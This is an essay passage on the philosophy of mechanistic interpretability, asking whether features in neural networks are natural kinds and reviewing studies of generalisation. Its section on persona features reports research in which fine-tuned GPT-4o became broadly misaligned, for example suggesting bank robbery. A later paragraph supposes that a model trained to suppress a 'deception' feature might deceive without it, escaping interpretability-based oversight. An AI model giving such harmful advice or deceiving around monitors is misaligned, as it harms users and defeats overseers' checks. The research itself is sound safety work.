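Language models rarely do anything as tidy as modular addition. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether knowing a model's mechanism on familiar inputs helps predict its performance on unfamiliar ones (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025). They mainly used Llama 3 8B Instruct and gave it five tasks, such as deciding whether an item's price fell within a given range. They then altered the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as by replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

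Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses an algorithm that earlier research found in the model. Part of the model's activation holds one of the algorithm's variables, such as the order of the names in the task about Juana and Kristi. The researchers copy the variable's value from the new input into the model's runs on several sentences it has already completed correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm requires, the researchers predict that the model will also be right about the new input.

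Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the most successful method that uses the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its answer).

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
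|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings with altered inputs. Its advantage was largest on tasks where researchers already understood the algorithm well. On ordinary multiple-choice questions it did slightly worse than confidence, probably because questions about algebra and international law have little in common apart from their format.

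These results are good evidence that some internal states matter to success on new inputs. They also show that a state can cause an output without explaining success. Some states in early layers strongly affected the model's answers but did not predict well whether those answers would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it then makes a mistake.

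However, the method runs the model on each new input to check whether the mechanism operates, rather than assuming that it will. The results therefore support only the claim that when the mechanism is working, the answer is usually right. The argument about features also requires a reason to think the mechanism will work in cases nobody has examined, and the drop in accuracy from 98% to 83% suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

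### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also generalise very well within one task without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for unseen solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

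Newton's law of gravitation determined all of this motion. To test whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces for orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. When they gave another model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

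The five formulas probably don't describe five laws inside the network. A search for a formula will return one even when none fits well, and the result can easily change from sample to sample. The test may also have been harsh, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, but its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Representing mass would therefore have done little to help the model with its original task. Vafa and colleagues compare the model to Johannes Kepler, who could predict planetary orbits from their shapes before Newton explained them with forces. If only positions need summarising, a description using ellipses may be as good as one that mentions gravity.

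Still, the model's almost perfect predictions on new solar systems did not show that it had learned Newton's law, and this success did not carry over to a closely related task. Vafa and colleagues tested the model's behaviour after further training but did not look for features inside it, so they can't say which internal states produced its successes.

Freeborn describes a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. A probe could recover the contents of individual squares from the model's activations with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The board state encoded in the model therefore seems to cause its predictions, and it helps explain why the predicted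 moves are legal in new games.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models and then gave them new tasks that depended on the board. If a model relied on the board, it should have treated two games that led to the same position alike. On this measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70, and one that had learned nothing about Othello scored 0.71. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to predict the whole board, it often got squares wrong but the set of legal moves right. A board feature can therefore explain a model's success at choosing moves without explaining how the model generalises to other tasks that depend on the board.

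### A persona as an explanation

Models can also generalise in ways their developers do not want. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of bad advice in one field such as health or car maintenance. The model began to misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

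To find out why, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from ordinary text. They gave the model 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour and picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most since the narrow training. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most reliably made it misbehave. The latent with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that strengthening a bad character made the bad advice easier to produce but also brought out the character's other habits.

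One objection is that this explanation is circular, since the researchers chose the latents partly because they produce misbehaviour. If "misaligned persona feature" just means whatever makes the model misbehave when someone turns it up, then citing the feature to explain misbehaviour is like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Lewis's remark about "necessitation" applies here too, since calling a latent a persona does not give it the power to explain anything.

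Wang and colleagues have some evidence that avoids this circularity. The latent's response to dubious characters in ordinary text is independent of anything the retrained models did. When the researchers ignored the 44 prompts and ranked latents only by how their activity had changed on the training examples, the toxic persona latent was still among the top 100, along with three related to sarcasm. Its activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although tests found no misbehaviour until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was therefore a warning sign before there was any measured misbehaviour to define it by. However, the researchers had discovered the latent using models that misbehaved, and they say they do not know how well the method would find an unforeseen problem.

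Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, came closer to avoiding this circularity. They worked with four openly available models and selected 126 of the latents that had changed most, using written descriptions of what each responds to, such as manipulation or sarcasm. They tested what the latents did only after selecting them, and found that 25 (20%) could cause coherent misbehaviour. In three of the models, they also tested 50 latents chosen at random from the same pool. On average, these produced misbehaviour in at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected latents. What a latent responds to is therefore a useful guide to what it does, though most of the selected latents did not cause coherent misbehaviour.

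Other results make it harder to say that persona features explain the misbehaviour. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one latent led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas narrow training never produced more than 35%. Strengthening a latent this much may put the model into a state that training does not produce. How much a latent changed during training also did not predict how much misbehaviour it could cause. In two of the models, weakening the latent that was best at causing misbehaviour did not reliably stop the misbehaviour. A state that can cause a behaviour is not necessarily what caused it in a particular model.

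For each of 23 latents, Vetter and colleagues also trained the models on the web pages that activated it most strongly, many of which were about villains or domination. Activity rose as expected for 21 of the latents, but the models did not become coherently misaligned, and their answers often started to resemble web pages. For three of the latents, the researchers also tried tidier versions of the human-written text, which again failed to produce coherent misalignment. Training on new questions and answers that another model wrote from some of the same pages did produce some coherent misalignment. A more active persona latent is evidently not enough to cause it. It is still unknown whether the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text made the difference.

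The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, while the same amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But at the end of a longer run, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore remove most of the broad misbehaviour while leaving some of the narrow habit that gave rise to it. About 120 examples would have been enough to make a finding about the misaligned model out of date, though these experiments do not show whether retraining made the persona latent less active or weakened its effect on the output.

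### Rules and patchworks

Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* may explain why some of these explanations extend to new cases and others don't. Networks often learn real regularities, but usually as a patchwork of local rules that don't follow from any common principle. Their internal variables may also fail to match the natural variables of the task. In Freeborn's example, a network learned to draw a curve through the positions of Mars that Tycho Brahe observed in the sixteenth century. It could fill in the gaps between positions, but the curve did not reveal the shape of the orbit. When Freeborn built in the assumption that planets move in ellipses, the system estimated the orbit's eccentricity, or departure from a circle, at 0.096, compared with the modern figure of 0.093.

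Freeborn gives several reasons to expect patchworks of local rules. Large networks can fit almost any data, so many different patchworks would fit. Training improves a network in small steps, which makes local rules easier to find than general ones. Once the local rules work well enough, replacing them brings little improvement. Freeborn attributes the change to a general rule in modular addition partly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. The task also had a simple rule to find, which helped. Where these conditions are missing, patchworks may last. Freeborn cites a study in which Nikankin and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which was neither memorisation nor the general rule.

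This bears on premise 5. Freeborn borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis between a unified theory, in which evidence for one part supports the others, and a "monstrous" one, which joins unrelated claims. If a network adds by the clock method, getting 3 + 1 right is some evidence that it will get 3 + 5 right, because both answers depend on where it has put 3, but not if it has memorised a table. So before we extend a finding to new inputs, we need evidence that the same mechanism handles both the old inputs and the new ones.

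Freeborn's hypothesis is hard to test. He says that networks *often* have fractured understanding and allows that some do not, so a network with a single general rule would not refute it. His own examples are small, and he leaves large language models for later work. But researchers can test the claim one task at a time. Huang and colleagues' method checks whether a variable found in one set of inputs has the same function in another. For French, researchers could find the relevant subspace using legal prose and then check whether it has the same function in text messages, which they could not learn by testing more legal prose.

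## Natural kinds and where the comparison fails

Researchers can generalise without universals. Biologists learn a lot about tigers by studying a few of them, although Armstrong would probably have denied that there is a universal of being a tiger. Tigers are plausibly a natural kind, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and so supports prediction and explanation. If features are natural kinds, findings about some of a feature's instances might extend to the rest even if the instances share nothing strictly identical.

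Sharing a natural property isn't enough to make things a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that all objects with a mass of one kilogram share a natural property but don't form a kind. We can infer little else about an object from its mass, but if we know that a liquid is diethyl ether, we can infer its boiling point, its smell and how it reacts. As Millikan observes in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, a chemist who has found the boiling point of one pure sample has found it for diethyl ether in general. Activations that score above 3 along some direction share a property, but they would form a kind only if they were also alike in many other ways.

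The members of a natural kind also need to be alike for a common reason. Jade is two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which share many properties for different reasons. Something we learn about nephrite may also be true of jadeite, but only by luck. French legal prose and French text messages might be like this if a model reached similar scores for them by different internal routes.

### Shared natures

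Essentialists say that each natural kind has an essence, which all its members have and nothing else does. They usually take gold's essence to be its atomic number, 79, which explains gold's other properties. They also usually require an essence to be intrinsic, so that a thing has it whatever its surroundings.

A high French score does not meet this standard, because its effect depends on the weights of the next layer. In a rotated copy of the model, the same score along the same direction doesn't indicate French. An essentialist could include the weights in the essence, but then each trained network would have its own kinds, with no members outside copies of that network. Some essentialists also deny that one natural kind can shade into another, but French scores do shade into non-French ones.

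Armstrong, like some other philosophers, reduces kinds to universals. On this view, a kind is just the universals its members have, so being an electron might just be having a certain mass, charge and spin. This doesn't help the case for features, because the reduction needs the shared universals that the natural-kinds proposal was meant to do without. The reduction probably excludes tigers as well, which suggests that it sets too strict a standard for most of science outside physics and chemistry.

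### Clusters and what holds them together

Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) defended a looser account that fits biology better. It argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Boyd called these homeostatic property cluster kinds, by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. The members of a species share many traits, though few have all of them, and interbreeding helps keep the population similar. Wittgenstein's games also form a cluster, but in a homeostatic kind, causes hold the cluster together regardless of what people call it.

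For a French feature, the cluster might include these properties:

- It is active on French words.
- Its activity on a word depends on the language of the surrounding text.
- Removing it harms the model's French more than its other languages.
- Strengthening it makes the model more likely to write French.
- Researchers find a similar direction when they repeat the search with a new seed.

Boyd did not discuss neural networks, but training is the obvious candidate for the mechanism. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting text. French words mostly occur near other French words, so a state that makes all of them more likely prevents many errors. If one training step weakened the link between that state and French output, errors on French text would rise, and later steps would tend to repair the link. If this explanation is right, the cluster should not form in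 a model trained on text that switches language at random after every word.

However, the repairs stop when training ends. A finished model has fixed weights, and its French cluster persists only because nothing disturbs it. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, describes a similar difficulty in biology. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but don't interbreed. Much of the likeness comes from their common ancestry and the lack of anything to disrupt it, which is more like inertia than homeostasis. Slater also notes that an up quark's charge and spin go together with no apparent mechanism. And a mechanism isn't enough unless it makes the cluster stable enough for the predictions we want.

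Slater therefore drops the mechanism and requires only a kind of stability he calls "cliquish". If five friends form a clique, seeing three of them at the mall is good evidence that the other two are there, though not of how long they will stay. A cluster of properties is cliquishly stable if having some of them makes it likely that a thing has the rest. This must hold for many different selections from the cluster, and it must be the case that it would still have held if circumstances had been somewhat different.

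Researchers could apply this test by checking many latents for three of the five French properties and counting how often the other two are also present. The existing evidence suggests that such properties cluster to some extent, but don't always all occur together. Removing latents that responded to French text also affected the model's French. But when researchers selected persona latents by what they responded to, only a fifth of them could cause coherent misbehaviour. The latent labelled "references to coffee" was active on both coffee and coffins.

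According to Slater, how much stability a kind needs depends on what a science uses it for. Suppose birds with small or large beaks survive better than those in between, so that natural selection is slowly splitting a species in two. The species is still a useful kind for a conservationist, who doesn't need it to last for a million years. Similarly, a company that monitors one unchanging model needs less stability in its features than a researcher who wants a finding to still hold after retraining.

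### Cars, chairs and copies

According to Millikan, the members of some kinds are alike for historical reasons. They were copied from one another or from the same original, or the same environment shaped them. One of her examples is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The cars all came from a single plan and similar machines, so they had the same door handles, and their fenders tended to rust before their bodies did. Chairs are less uniform, but most copy earlier chairs and all have to fit human bodies, so we know roughly what to expect when someone offers to bring one. These historical kinds allow exceptions, because copying is imperfect and environments change.

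Copies of a trained model are more alike than any two Valiants. A finding about a feature in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B extends to every other copy, because they have the same weights. But just as studying a thousand Valiants would not tell us how Fords rust, studying a thousand copies of the same model gives us no more evidence that other models have the feature than studying one does.

Separately trained models have a weaker historical connection, which comes from the similar web text and methods that developers use to train most of them. Their French features could still form a rough historical kind. That would fit the partial matches researchers have found between models, and we should expect exceptions where the training differs.

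Millikan also explains why playing the same role is not enough to let us generalise from one feature to another. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions but use different bones and muscles, so the anatomy of one is a poor guide to that of another. She argues that humans, Martians and independently designed robots could not share a single science of psychology, even if their mental states had the same functional definitions. We would know that a robot's beliefs met the definition of belief, but we would have no reason to expect anything else we had learned about human beliefs to hold for them. Similarly, if "French feature" just means whatever state makes a model handle French, then every French feature does so by definition. To learn more about one model's French feature by studying another's, we need a reason to think that the two are alike in other respects.

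In her view, few historical kinds support a science, because few belong to a higher kind from which investigators can know what to measure. Chemists know before they examine a new compound that it will have a characteristic boiling point. For features to support a science, "feature" would have to work like "compound", so that researchers knew in advance which properties a newly discovered feature would have and which of them would be the same in all its instances. They don't yet know much of this sort. Even a single latent, such as the one about coffee and health, can have different effects at different steering strengths.

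### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's standard is more permissive. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the system that is much shorter than a fully detailed one and still predicts what the system will do. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without working out what happens to each cell, that a glider will be 100 squares away diagonally after 400 steps if nothing gets in its way.

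The clock algorithm for modular addition easily meets Dennett's standard, because one short rule replaces thousands of separate answers. But many latents from SAEs trained on random networks also have short descriptions that predict when they are active. Those patterns are real too, though they come from the text and not from anything the network learned. The standard therefore doesn't separate the features that interpretability researchers care about from the rest.

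In a similar debate among linguists and philosophers, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that linguistic structures are real patterns in both people and language models. For instance, the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" agrees with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. The notion of a grammatical subject predicts this far more simply than a record of neural activity could.

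In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Raphaël Millière argued that "real pattern" is too broad, since many stable statistical regularities qualify. Linguistic theories traditionally propose algorithms for building sentences, and Millière thinks we should test whether a model carries out those algorithms by using causal abstraction, the method researchers applied to the sentence about Juana and Kristi. A very flexible map between the algorithm and the model could make any algorithm fit, so Millière would allow only fairly simple maps and require the algorithm to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

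In another commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in what people say or in how they think. They also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the analogy with the Game of Life. The game's simple rules produce complicated shapes, whereas Futrell and Mahowald treat grammar as a tidy description of a messy network. If the analogy holds, grammar might be more like the underlying rules. Nefdt and Ladyman add that real patterns depend on modal structure, which concerns what would happen under different conditions, and that several models can each capture part of it. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language to the extent that they capture this structure.

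Futrell and Mahowald's reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), proposes belief as a better analogy than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably no single thing in the head is this belief. The concept of belief still helps us predict what people will do. In the same way, a linguistic pattern can be real without corresponding neatly to any one mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald also doubt that there will always be a clear answer about which algorithm a model is running.

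This is a good defence of "subject" and "belief", but a weaker defence of features. If the category of subject can be real without a matching mechanism, its reality is no evidence that a particular direction encodes it. To show that a direction does encode it, a researcher needs something closer to Millière's stricter test.

### Patterns that people do not use

If natural kinds are independent of human interests, networks might find some that people have missed. Buckner (2020) considers this possibility in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network. For instance, a change that people cannot see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

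Such mistakes may reveal something about real gibbons. In an experiment that Buckner discusses, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier only on altered images with labels that looked wrong. It then labelled ordinary images with reliable accuracy. Eric Wallace objected that knowledge had leaked from the original network, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only the patterns people can't see could have carried that knowledge.

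The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why we expect emeralds to stay green rather than "grue", which means green before a certain date or blue after it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had disposed people to notice the similarities that lead to successful predictions. Networks have no such evolutionary history. But Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow our natural sense of similarity, so Buckner thinks he might have welcomed predictive patterns that only a machine can detect.

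Buckner warns, however, that some of these patterns may be artefacts of the network's processing. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, though the horn itself does not change. This Doppler effect misleads listeners who don't know about it, but those who do can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do with storms. Unlike an artefact that an SAE creates, a pattern of this sort is one the network really uses, so it could be a real feature of the model and still mislead us about gibbons. Buckner recommends looking for the same pattern with many different networks, but points out that we may not know which design choices to vary until we know what causes the artefact.

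In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) is more cautious about saying that networks have concepts. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that functions as a concept on certain tasks but lacks other properties of human concepts, such as a link to conscious thought. The Actually Smart Hans problem arises when a network succeeds because it has found something important that its users cannot identify. The name reverses the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

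A proxy only has to match the concept on particular tasks, so it is a poor basis for predictions about other tasks. The Othello models may be an example, because their internal board was good enough for choosing legal moves but did not transfer well to other tasks that depended on the board.

López-Rubio was more optimistic in 2021 about the categories that networks find. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), he argued that image networks develop natural categories of objects without human supervision. He acknowledged that people's biases affect how they interpret a network's units and that networks sometimes spread a category over many units, and he left open whether the categories were proper concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't have. He adds that if networks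 arrived at our categories just by solving prediction problems, people might have done so too, without the innate sense of similarity that Quine proposed.

### Does it matter that people made them?

Calling learned features natural kinds may seem odd, because they depend on human choices at every stage. Engineers decide a network's size, design and training objective, and people wrote most of the text it is trained on.

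Things made by people can belong to natural kinds. Synthetic vitamin C is the same substance as the vitamin C in an orange. All known rutherfordium is synthetic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a good candidate for a natural kind. In both cases, chemical structure determines which kind a sample belongs to, even when people made the sample.

Car models and dog breeds are harder cases, because people chose many of the characteristics that define them. Breeders produced the dachshund by selecting dogs with short legs and long backs. But dachshunds are also prone to spinal problems, which the breeders did not want and which a vet can predict from the breed. The rusting of the Valiant's fenders is similar. People created these groups but still had to discover many of the consequences.

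Boyd's account of natural kinds allows for mixed cases. We can define "fish fork" largely as we please, but we have to define "gene" to suit the causes we are trying to understand. Legal marriage in New York is a mixture, because it depends partly on consent, a psychological matter, and partly on rules about who may perform the ceremony. The circles that networks use for modular addition are more like genes than fish forks, because no engineer designed them and researchers had to find out how they worked. SAE latents are more like marriages, because what they respond to depends partly on the model and partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

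Ian Hacking worried that classifying people changes how they behave, which then changes the groups being classified. Boyd replied that our theories can affect the world through ordinary causes without making facts about it true by convention. Classifying features could have a similar effect. If a company trained a model to keep a "deception" feature inactive, the model might learn to deceive people without using it. There would still be a fact about how the retrained model worked, but the old finding about deception would no longer be a good guide to it.

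### Other differences

A small amount of fine-tuning (further training) can change what a feature does, whereas gold does not stop being gold so easily. The best reply is that a kind can be stable even if its members are not. A nuclear reaction can turn an atom of gold into mercury without changing what gold is, and Slater likewise requires only that a kind's properties go together, not that each member keeps them. This answers the philosophical objection, but in practice researchers still have to check after each round of fine-tuning whether the model has the feature.

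Features also have vague boundaries, but so do species. Boyd argues that this vagueness is no defect, because new species evolve through intermediate populations, and a sharp boundary would hide how this happens. His defence works for features when we understand what causes the vagueness. If a French latent responds more weakly to a French noun after a Spanish phrase, the cause may be a real mixture of languages or interference between overlapping directions. But the defence doesn't apply if the boundary depends only on the cut-off a researcher chose.

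Biologists can study thousands of tigers, but only a few organisations train the largest language models, often using much the same data. Researchers can partly make up for this by training small models as often as they like, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of tigers. How much researchers learn from each new model depends on how it is related to the ones they have already studied.

| Two models | Main reason for them to be alike | What a shared feature would show |
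|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Identical weights | Nothing about other models |
| A model and a fine-tuned version of it | Shared ancestry | The feature survived that training |
| Same design and data, different seeds | Same training | The feature doesn't depend on the seed |
| Different designs and very different data | Whatever their data have in common | The feature probably reflects something in the world |

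Finally, we have no settled science to determine which features are real. Scientists can be wrong about kinds even in mature fields. They once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, and biologists no longer think that reptiles form a natural kind. The best reply is that a kind can exist before scientists recognise it. People could identify gold fairly well long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and Boyd expects scientists to revise their definitions as they learn more.

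There may also be more than one correct set of features. The philosopher John Dupré's "promiscuous realism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that the world has many overlapping kinds, which suit different purposes. Calla lilies are lilies to a gardener but do not belong to the genus *Lilium*. Two SAEs that divide a model differently could therefore both be right. But researchers would still need evidence that each SAE's divisions support predictions about the model, and they do not yet agree on what that evidence should be. They have no standard test for whether a latent is a feature, as chemists do for whether a sample is gold. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation", one about standing for something and the other about function. A test of a state's function inside a network may therefore not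 establish what, if anything, the state stands for outside the network.

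## What interpretability claims need to be true

The claim "this model has a deception feature" can mean that researchers can tell from the model's activations when it is deceiving someone, that they have found the state that leads it to deceive, or that they expect to find a similar state in other models. The table sorts such claims into six kinds and shows how much of the argument about features each kind depends on.

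| Claim | What it needs | Evidence that would support it | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can decode deception from the activations | Deceptive and honest activations that differ | A probe that works on new examples but not on random labels | All five premises |
| The model uses this information | Ordinary causal influence, the weak form of premise 4 | Changing the state changes what the model does, and changing other states doesn't | A single correct feature |
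| This latent is the unit the model uses | A state that is there whatever the method (premise 2), with instances at least closely alike (a weak premise 1) | Methods with different biases find it, and rival candidates fail | Other models |
| The finding holds on new inputs | Weak forms of premises 4 and 5 | Tests on inputs that differ in ways that might matter | The model's own units |
| The finding holds in other models | Recurrence in some stated respect (premise 3) | The same result in separately trained models | Strict identity |
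| The model has no deceptive state | A complete list of the states through which it could deceive, and a way to detect them | Low miss rates on many kinds of deception | Strict identity and other models |

### Decoded, used, or the model's own unit

A model may make little use of a property that is easy to decode. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the model relied on that property.

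In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activity represents something. For French, they would be:

- **Information:** a probe can recover from the pattern whether the text is French.
- **Use:** removing that information makes the model worse at its task.
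- **Misrepresentation:** copying the pattern from a French sentence into an English one makes the model more likely to treat the English as French.

The last test reflects an old idea in the philosophy of mind, that a state represents something only if it could be wrong about it. Passing all three tests is good evidence that the model uses the information, but a direction can pass them without being one of the model's own units.

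Suppose that a model uses only the first of two numbers to handle French, and that a French word produces (3, 0). A researcher who has mistaken (0.8, 0.6) for the French direction ablates it. The word scores 2.4 along that direction, so the ablation leaves (1.08, −1.44). The first number has fallen by 64%, so the model handles French worse, and the experiment seems to confirm the wrong direction. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to compare (0.8, 0.6) with other candidate directions, including (1, 0).

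Joshi and colleagues place counterfactual claims above the claims that interventions support. A counterfactual claim is about one particular run. Suppose a model has completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One such claim is that it would have written "Rome" if its fifth layer had been in the state that "The Colosseum is in" produces. They argue that patching the layer does not settle whether this is true, because we also need a model of what to hold fixed.

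That seems too strict for a question about activations. The network is deterministic until it picks a word, so researchers can rerun it on the same input with one layer changed and see how the output changes. The difficulty does arise for a question such as "would it have answered differently if it had not been deceiving?", because nobody knows which other states should change along with the deception.

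### Which findings carry over to new inputs

Suppose researchers look for an honesty direction by comparing honest answers with deceptive ones, and the deceptive answers happen to be more formal. A direction that tracks formality would separate the two sets as well as one that tracks honesty. More answers of the same sort would not help tell the two directions apart, but a few informal lies would. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations that the available evidence can't distinguish an equivalence class. They compare this situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

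The argument that causal assumptions decide which findings generalise rests on cases where the evidence leaves two explanations open. If the explanations disagree about a new input, the evidence doesn't favour either prediction. Researchers need either a test that separates the explanations or a reason to assume that one of them is false. Beebee's objection to Armstrong has the same form, since a connection that has held up to now and a timeless one fit the same observations.

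Some methods come with proofs of what they recover under stated assumptions. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. If the pairs vary enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change between them, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers only a mixture of the two. The proof also doesn't show that the model computes with the recovered concepts.

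How precisely researchers need to identify a state depends on what they want to do with it. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier still works if the method has mixed the underlying variables linearly. Steering may require the right subspace, and editing one item of knowledge requires the individual direction. SAEs that find the same plane but different axes within it would therefore suffice for a classifier but not for an edit.

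Researchers can also use the theory of transportability, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed for causal inference in general. It gives conditions under which an effect measured in one setting applies in another, given what differs between them. For language models, however, nobody has a full account of how deployment differs from the tests, or of which differences affect the causal path from a state to the output. The causal argument is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than for establishing that a finding will hold.

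### Does a useful decomposition need metaphysics?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability should aim at what is really in the model. They call the field a "strange science" because researchers already know every weight and can repeat any experiment exactly, yet still have to study the network as naturalists study an animal. Researchers explain the network's behaviour by positing features they can't directly see, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

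"A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability" counts an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the model itself, refers to real entities, traces the causes step by step and could be shown to be false. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. One that predicts the right outputs can still be unfaithful, because a different algorithm could produce the same outputs.

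They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot. This is compatible with realism if the model determines which explanations are faithful and the researcher's purpose determines which of those to use. But then the claim that a latent is *the* unit needs a qualification, such as "at this level of precision".

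Others doubt that interpretability needs to aim at reality. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging methods by their results on measurable tasks, chosen because success on them would bring researchers closer to some ultimate goal. Williams and colleagues, who reject the idea of one true decomposition, would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Some developers already take a similar approach in their writing. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, describes SAE features and other interpretability methods as "practical tools".

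Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task matters only if we can learn something from it about cases beyond that task. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and some of them may fail in those other cases. Probes built on SAE latents, for instance, have failed when the inputs changed.

The pragmatist can accept this without accepting universals, or even a single correct decomposition. A steering direction that mixes deception with formality may be useful for years, but the pragmatist still needs a reason to expect it to keep working.

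### What two models might have in common

A claim about other models has to specify how the models are alike. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of likeness, which he calls axes of correspondence. His examples are attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words the model uses as it processes each word.

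| Axis | Two models correspond if the heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Positional | are in the same layer, or equally far through the network |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training |
| Relational | interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott holds that two components must at least match on the functional axis to count as the same. Similarities on the other axes give more reason to expect that what we learn about one component will be true of the other. This partly answers Millikan's objection that we can infer little else from a shared role, because researchers can check which other similarities accompany the role.

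As a test case, Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. At 16 points in training he ran the models on ten English stories, measured how much of each head's attention went to the preceding token, and recorded the highest-scoring head in each model.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. The heads' positions were less consistent. Even among the smallest models, which differed only in their seeds, the head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. In larger models the heads tended to appear slightly earlier and reach higher scores.

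Two of these results are weaker than they look. Larger models have more heads, so their best head may score higher partly because there are more to choose from. The scores over time correlated at 0.95 on average between models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise at a similar point will correlate strongly. The shared timing is more informative, though all the models came from one family and learned from the same data. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not how this affected the models' predictions, so the study did not test the functional axis.

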